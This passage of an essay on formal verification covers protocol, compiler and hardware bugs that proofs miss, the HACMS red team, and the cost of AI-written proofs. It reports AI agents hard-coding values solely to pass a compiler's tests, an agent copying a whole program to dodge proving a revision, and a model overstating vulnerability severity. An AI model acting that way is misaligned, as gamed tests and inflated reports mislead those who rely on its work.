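Bugs can also arise between two components that both have proofs. In WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, a four-message handshake gives a phone and an access point a fresh key, and an encryption protocol then uses the key to protect data. Researchers had proved both designs secure.

Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains how he and Frank Piessens broke the combination. The encryption protocol gives each packet a number, called a nonce, and uses the key and the nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits, k. It encrypts a message m as m xor k. This is secure only if the same key and nonce never occur together twice. If two messages use the same stream, an eavesdropper can compute

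(m₁ xor k) xor (m₂ xor k) = m₁ xor m₂

and anyone who can guess m₁ then learns m₂.

When the phone receives the handshake's third message, it installs the key and starts numbering its packets. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, and the phone reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering. An attacker positioned between them can cause this by blocking the reply and letting the repeated message through.

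Both theorems remained true. The handshake kept the key secret and confirmed both identities, and the encryption was secure as long as no nonce repeated. But the handshake proofs did not model when the phone installs the key, so nobody had proved that the phone would install it only once.

Every Wi-Fi device that Vanhoef tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack. Windows and iOS resisted the version described here because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message. Some Linux and Android devices were the worst affected. They followed the standard's suggestion to erase the key from memory after installing it, so when they reinstalled the key, they installed all zeros.

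The attack complicates de Moura's argument for building software out of verified parts. He writes that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". That is true, but WPA2 had no shared specification. The encryption protocol needed a guarantee that the phone would never restart the numbering under the same key, which the handshake's theorem did not provide. Later researchers built a more complete model in which nonces can repeat and the attack appears. They proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret.

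### Compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 C compilers for translation errors using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Csmith avoids code whose result the C language leaves open, so each program has one correct output. If the same program gives different outputs when compiled with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong.

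In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 > 255 came out as true. If that comparison had been a length check, the program would have accepted a bad length despite a valid proof about its source code. Turning off optimisation would not have avoided every bug, because 23 of those in GCC and LLVM appeared without it.

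The study also included CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof. It had six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that reads C and works out the types of expressions. One affected this line:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The value of (1 && x) is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert returned 0 because it treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into 4,294,967,295.

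Two more bugs came from the machine model. A PowerPC instruction has a signed 16-bit offset, which can't be lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced −44,432. Its model didn't include this limit because the developers expected the next tool, the assembler, to reject impossible values, which it did.

Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years looking for wrong code caused by CompCert's proved optimisations and found none. They found bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. They also found a handful of crashes in CompCert itself, which its theorem does not rule out. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the code that handles types.

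Lean had a similar problem in 2026. Its definition of a low-level string function returns an empty string when the requested piece starts far beyond the end of the original. Trail of Bits discovered that in versions up to 4.33.1, the compiled function returned the entire original string instead. A theorem about a program that used this function would be proved for the empty string, while users of the compiled program would get the full one. If an attacker could choose the starting position, the program might reveal text it had been proved to withhold.

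### What seL4 assumes about the hardware

The seL4 project publishes a list of the assumptions behind its own proofs. Besides the start-up code and hand-written assembly, the main ones concern hardware:

- The processor works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the caches correctly, so that they affect only the speed of the system and not its results.
- Devices do not write to memory that belongs to the kernel.
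- For confidentiality, the model includes every way in which information can travel.

Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. An attacker who controls a card's driver could tell the card to overwrite the kernel, even if the kernel's code is correct. System designers therefore have to disable this feature, trust the driver, or use hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

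The seL4 team acknowledges that the assumption about confidentiality is false for real hardware, because the model leaves out timing.

Even when an assumption is reasonable, writing it down precisely can take years. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, argue that proofs about real systems need well-tested models of every layer, including the processor, the compiler's intermediate language, and program linking and loading. Some layers are internally inconsistent. For example, one part of GCC assumes that the origin of a memory address matters, while another treats addresses as plain numbers, and these assumptions permit different optimisations.

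Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend models that a computer can run as tests. Engineers can then run a program on real hardware and check whether the model allows the result. This can reveal a mistake in the model before anyone relies on a proof about it, but only if the tests observe the relevant behavior. For example, a test that compares register values will not detect a leak through timing.

### Spectre

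Researchers announced the most famous leak of this type, Spectre, in January 2018. It affects most fast processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next. Suppose a server runs this code, where src holds a message of m bytes and the attacker chooses i ≥ 0:

```
if i < m then
    y := table[512 * src[i]]
```

It is easy to prove that this code never reads past the end of the message, because the check ensures that i < m. But an attacker can still use it to read a secret byte that lies beyond the message:

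1. The attacker sends many valid values of i, so the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker sends a value of i that points to the secret, at a moment when the processor has to wait for m to arrive from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses that i < m and continues.
3. It reads the secret byte s, and then reads table[512 × s]. This brings that part of the table into the cache, a small and fast memory.
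4. When m arrives, the processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but the entry stays in the cache.

The attacker then measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible table entries. The fastest one reveals s.

In an ordinary machine model, the processor runs one instruction at a time and never reaches the second line when i ≥ m, so the proof of memory safety is correct for that model. The code can even satisfy the definition of constant-time execution, because in the model the secret byte doesn't affect any branch or address.

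Verifying the processor would not necessarily rule out leaks like Spectre. Lee and Kang proved that their out-of-order design gives the results that the RISC-V specification allows. That specification doesn't cover how long a read takes, so a processor could satisfy it and still have such a leak.

Programmers can defend this code by adding an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead, or by forcing i to a safe value whenever the check fails. Researchers have also included the processor's wrong guesses in their models and proved programs secure against them. These proofs cover only the kinds of guess in the model, and processor makers seldom publish full details of how their chips guess.

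Hardware faults can also invalidate a proof's guarantees. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. This violates the assumption, made in nearly every software proof, that memory keeps the values a program stores in it.

### Attacking a verified drone

Almost no proof covers the last row of the table, configuration and people. If someone tells an attacker their password, a login program that works perfectly will let the attacker in. A well-designed system can still limit the damage afterwards. DARPA's HACMS programme tested this, and attackers with control of Linux on Boeing's helicopter could not get past seL4.

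In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter before Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. According to DARPA, a red team quickly broke into the original helicopter and reached its flight-control computer. The team then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt version, but failed.

Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that the team gave the quadcopter a similar setup in August 2015, with seL4 and an untrusted copy of Linux for the red team to attack. In a later helicopter flight, the attack came from malicious camera software and a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

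DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021, and nobody broke in there either. The seL4 community's announcement, *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, does not include how many people tried or for how long, so it adds little to the red team's result.

The before-and-after comparison of the helicopter is the strongest evidence here, but it does not isolate the effect of the kernel's proof, because the engineers also rewrote software in safer languages and generated parts of the system from a checked design. Six weeks without a successful attack also does not show what a better-funded attacker could do in a year.

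### Where the remaining bugs are

The three searches that counted bugs had similar results:

| System | Search | Faults in the proved part | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 106 million fuzzing runs | None | 2 |
| CompCert | Six CPU-years of random programs | None that produced wrong code | 8, not counting crashes |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | More than eight months of testing and review | None in the protocols | 16 |

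These are only five systems, and a search can miss bugs, but Fonseca and colleagues offer a good reason to expect the pattern. One mistake is enough to make unverified code violate its intended property, while a proved component does so only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or tools contain another that hides it.

An attacker also needs only one exploitable bug. If a proof removes nine of a program's ten, the attacker can still use the tenth, though it may take longer to find. Proving the decompressor in lean-zip correct did not protect against an attack through the archive parser.

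A proof is more useful when the unproved part is small enough to examine closely. In Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems, the code and specifications at the boundary between the proved and unproved parts were typically only a few hundred lines. The researchers wrote tests for that boundary and for the verification tools, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

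Proof restricts an attacker most when the verified component isolates the other components from each other. On an ordinary computer, an attacker who exploits a bug in the camera software may go on to control the whole machine. On the rebuilt helicopter, the attacker also had to get past seL4 by finding a flaw in the kernel's unproved code, its configuration or the hardware.

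## Cost, upkeep and adoption

Whoever pays for a proof is buying a lower chance of a successful attack, and every bug that remains outside the proof reduces what it is worth. A proof is worth its price if

cost of the proof and its upkeep < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where L is the loss a successful attack would cause, p₀ is the chance of such an attack without the proof, and p₁ is the chance with it. Suppose L is $10 million. If a proof lowers the chance from 3% to 1%, it is worth up to $200,000. If attackers can usually get in through another bug, so that the chance falls only to 2.9%, it is worth up to $10,000.

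### Cheap code and cheap attacks

Kleppmann expects AI to change this calculation by making proofs cheaper and by producing code that somebody has to check. He would rather have that code proved correct than reviewed by a human. He also explains that developers may pay for too few proofs because users bear much of the loss from bugs. If a developer bears only a tenth of that loss, the proof worth $200,000 overall is worth only $20,000 to the developer.

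In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents a line. The compiler contained hard-coded values whose only purpose was to pass the tests. People cannot carefully review code at that pace, so de Moura wants agents to prove that their code is correct. He also thinks proofs could save money in industries such as aviation and medical devices, where certification takes years.

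His argument is about a future in which AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software. In September 2026, Spiwack still found verified software harder to produce with AI. He guesses that generating the proofs for his small logic solver cost about 100 times as much as generating the code. He usually used up his weekly token allowance in less than two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results.

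AI also raises p₀ by making attacks easier. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a benchmark of 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, wrote a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts. According to Anthropic, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mozilla had already fixed these vulnerabilities, so the result mainly shows how quickly attackers could exploit a published bug on computers that haven't installed the update.

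Attackers are also trying to break into networks with AI, which the benchmark did not involve. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico.

### A rough price for one proof

We can estimate how many tokens one of Anthropic's library proofs took from the figures for another large proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines, so it took about 460 tokens per line, including the model's reasoning and failed attempts.

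The 239 library proofs average about 750,000 lines. The developer Simon Willison gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens. At 460 tokens per line, one proof would therefore cost

750,000 × 460 × $40 / 1,000,000 ≈ $14,000

and all 239 would cost about $3.3 million. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost per proof |
|---|---|
| 460 output tokens per line, ignoring input | $14,000 |
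| The agent writes each line once, using 15 tokens | $450 |
| 460 output tokens per line, and ten input tokens for each output token, at $8 per million | $42,000 |

The true cost could be well below $14,000, because proofs about machine code repeat patterns far more than a proof of Fermat's theorem does. But the estimate leaves out salaries and failed proofs. The programming-language project Fiducia spent about $3,000 over four days having Claude work on a Rocq proof, and five lemmas were still unproved after more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing. If only half of such attempts succeed, each completed proof costs twice as much as a single attempt.

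Rechecking a finished proof is much cheaper. At the speed nanoda reached on the Riemann hypothesis proof, checking 750,000 lines would take just over a minute. If Rocq took 100 times longer, the check would take about two hours and cost $10 on a server that costs $5 an hour.

For a library of 4,000 lines, $14,000 is $3.50 per line, about a hundredth of seL4's $362. But the seL4 figure includes designing the kernel and proving that it behaves correctly, while the library proof only rules out crashes. The library proof would cost more than 17 times as much per line as the AI-written C compiler.

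Leip points out that some costs arise only once. All programs can share the proof checker and the processor model, so the cost per program falls as people verify more programs. Each program still needs its own proof and its own theorem statement, which people have to review.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one exact version of a program. When developers release a new version, the old theorem remains true of the old one, but most users will soon be running code without a proof. How much work this creates depends on what changed and on whether the proof is about source code or machine code:

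| Change | Proof about source code | Proof about machine code |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself | Repair the affected parts | Generate a new theorem and repair the proof |
| The compiler | No repair, but users must trust the new compiler | Generate a new theorem and repair the proof |
| A statically linked library | Check that the assumptions about it still hold | Generate a new theorem and repair the proof |
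| The proof assistant or solver | The proof may stop working | The proof may stop working |

Machine-code proofs are especially sensitive to small changes. If a programmer adds a single instruction near the start of a program, all the code after it moves. A proof that refers to fixed addresses will fail from that point on, even where the logic hasn't changed. The agent can reduce this problem by describing each function relative to its own starting address, so that lemmas about unchanged functions remain valid.

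De Moura warns in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proofs that depend on automatic solvers often break after a solver update, or when someone rewrites a specification in a logically equivalent form.

Agents are good at repairing proofs. A small change to a data type can break proofs in many files, and Spiwack found that agents could follow the change through the project, adding missing lemmas where they belonged. Once, however, his agent copied the whole program to avoid proving a revised version correct. At Microsoft, agents and tools help adapt proofs about the SymCrypt library when engineers optimise its code for particular processors. Lean FRO quotes Microsoft's Son Ho as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

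The cost of upkeep depends on how much of the proof an agent has to redo for each release. For example, if a library has a $14,000 proof and ten releases a year, upkeep costs another $14,000 a year when the agent redoes a tenth of the proof each time, and $140,000 a year when it has to start again.

Hardly anyone will read these proofs, and it is unclear who should maintain them. Kleppmann compares AI-written code with a proof to compiler output, which programmers rarely inspect. Proofs could be equally disposable if an agent can always write a new one. But agents are less predictable than compilers, and people would have to repair a proof they had never understood if the agent failed on the next version of the code or became too expensive to use, as it might.

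Spiwack ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he could not follow. When progress was slow, he could not tell whether the agent was off track or the proof was badly organised. Someone working by hand would have noticed the awkward parts and looked for a better design. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod worry more generally that engineers who depend on AI will lose the skills they need when it fails.

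### Finding bugs or ruling them out

Companies can also use AI to look for bugs and fix them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Galois reports that Mozilla later fixed 423 security bugs in one month with help from Mythos and other models, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

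Many projects cannot keep up with vulnerability reports. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, about one in eight. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some vulnerabilities without telling Anthropic. Checking severity also takes work. In a sample of 27 findings reported by Help Net Security, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one.

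Even a well-staffed project has no clear point at which to stop searching for bugs. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a co-founder of the verification company &Truth, framed the problem as "how do you know when you're done". If a search has a 95% chance of finding each exploitable bug, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is about 60% for a program with ten such bugs and about 0.6% for one with 100.

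Galois concludes that defenders will lose a race to find bugs, because an attacker needs only one. But Galois sells verification, and its calculation leaves out the possibility that an attacker with a similar model will have trouble finding the bugs the defender missed. That protection lasts only until a better model becomes available, whereas a proof would keep its value however good the attacker's model was.

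Bug-finding needs no formal specification and can examine any part of a system. It also combines well with proof. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) relays a report from Category Labs, which works on software for the Monad blockchain. Models often missed bugs when the company asked them to review its C++ code, but found them when it asked for Rocq proofs about the same code.

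Fuzzing is cheaper still once someone has written a harness, but it rarely finds errors that need very unusual inputs. Rewriting old C code in Rust lets the compiler rule out most memory errors for every input, and AI is lowering the cost of rewriting. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, projects such as TRACTOR, a DARPA programme for translating C into Rust, show that large-scale translation is becoming practical. Galois wants such translators to come with proofs that the new code behaves like the old.

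Rust's guarantee does not cover code that programmers mark as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as reading memory through a raw pointer. Lean FRO attributes about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code. Even Rust's standard library contains such code, and *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an open project to verify the library. The main obstacles include concurrency and functions that work on many types of data.

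| Defence | Main expense | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bug-finding | Checking reports and releasing fixes | Any kind of bug the model recognises | Bugs the model overlooks |
| Fuzzing | Writing harnesses and running them | Crashes on the inputs tried | Crashes on other inputs, and most logic errors |
| Rewriting in Rust | Translation and matching the old behaviour | Memory errors in safe code | Unsafe code, panics and logic errors |
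| Proof that a harness never crashes | The proof and its upkeep | Every input the theorem allows | Logic errors and other uses of the library |
| Proof of functional correctness | Specification, proof and upkeep | All the behaviour specified | Errors in the specification or outside the program |

For most programs, it makes sense to start with the cheaper defences, because they remove many bugs before anyone pays for a proof. A proof is more attractive for code that attackers can reach easily, that many other programs depend on, and that changes slowly.

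### Which programs are worth verifying

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis from April 2026, tries to identify such programs. It assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's size, as it seemed to in seL4. For the largest effort anyone might undertake, it uses 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work needed to develop Linux. If AI makes verification a times faster, the largest feasible program has n lines, where

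20 × (n / 10,000)² / a = 7,500

This gives about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 if a = 10, and 1.9 million if a = 100. To be cautious, the analysis rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Linux has about 40 million lines and Chrome about 50 million, so both are far too large under this model.

The analysis suggests five smaller candidates. The last column applies its formula with a tenfold speed-up:

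| Program | Use | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 50 |
| zlib | Compression | 55,000 | 61 |
| libcurl | Transferring data over networks | 149,000 | 444 |
| KVM | Virtual machines in Linux | 150,000 | 450 |
| SQLite | Databases in phones and browsers | 156,000 | 487 |

These estimates depend heavily on how people count lines. Lim and colleagues counted 17,445 lines in zlib, less than a third of the figure used here. With their count, the formula gives six person-years instead of 61.

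The analysis predicted that AI would speed up verification by a factor of three to ten over the next few years. By October, Anthropic and Theorem had produced proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks, including one with more than 46,000 lines. The prediction now looks much too cautious for proofs that a program does not crash. Proving that a program the size of SQLite works correctly would be far harder.

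A verified program improves security only if people use it. The analysis therefore recommends verifying widely used programs under 200,000 lines and planning for adoption from the start. For example, researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified library for secure connections, but its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so other developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. Mozilla did adopt HACL\*, although the unfamiliar style of its generated code was an obstacle.

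Funding is another obstacle when a proof's benefits are spread across many companies. If a $14,000 proof would save each of 1,000 companies $100, they would save $100,000 in total, but no company would have a reason to pay for it alone. Shared foundations, such as a precise model of C, have the same problem. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that no single company controls or profits from them. They want long-term funding of the kind other sciences receive for large shared projects, because ordinary research grants rarely pay for decades of maintenance.

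### Who is using it

Large technology companies have the most direct reason to pay, since they run the same code on huge numbers of machines. Microsoft is verifying new cryptographic code for SymCrypt. Barrett told Latent Space that Amazon's production systems call cvc5, a solver he helped create, billions of times a day. Several newer companies, including Theorem, Harmonic and Axiom, sell AI-based verification.

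Google's zerocopy team is building a tool called Anneal for unsafe Rust. A programmer who skips a bounds check usually explains why the index must be in range in a comment, which the compiler ignores. Lean FRO explains that with Anneal, the programmer writes the condition as a Lean specification in the code's documentation. For an operation that Lean cannot examine, the programmer can state its requirements and guarantees as an axiom, which reviewers must trust. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes Anneal as an emerging tool that could complement the company's existing methods for safe Rust.

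Public programmes have mostly paid for research and demonstrations, such as DARPA's work on the helicopter and TRACTOR. Private foundations may provide more funding. According to the April analysis, the OpenAI Foundation alone is likely to commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI risks, though verification would be only one possible use of that money.

Some security auditors use proof tools without promising a proof. The auditing company Least Authority says in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that it uses Lean and cvc5 to look for possible violations, then has people check whether each one is a real bug or a mistake in the model. The auditors can also see from the model which parts of a program it leaves out, such as network code, and examine those by hand.

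### Reasons to say no

Least Authority is cautious about formal verification because its clients' code is often new and changing, many clients have no complete specification, and an audit lasts only a few weeks. Developers might replace such a program before anyone finished specifying and verifying it.

Some software may never have a useful specification. Spiwack could state precisely what his logic solver should do, but not what its command-line interface or the code that reads its input should do. Even the solver needed an invariant of about 50 lines, which he got wrong at first. He thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program himself without a proof.

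De Moura proposes using a simple, slow program as the specification. This avoids some of this work, but developers still have to agree on what the slow program should do.

Maintainers may also refuse verified components. A volunteer who accepts one may have to learn a proof assistant, change how the project is built, and wait for a proof before every release. Maintainers who already struggle to process bug reports are unlikely to welcome this. Proofs about existing machine code require less work from maintainers, because an outside group can produce them without replacing the project's code. But that group then has to update the proofs for every release.

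Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod suggest a more gradual approach, in which developers begin with a partial specification written in the programming language they already use and run it alongside their ordinary tests. For the ZIP parser in lean-zip, the first version might require only that no file's listed size exceeds the size of the archive. Developers could use this rule to generate tests and catch mistakes straight away, then add a proof later if the parser turns out to be important enough.
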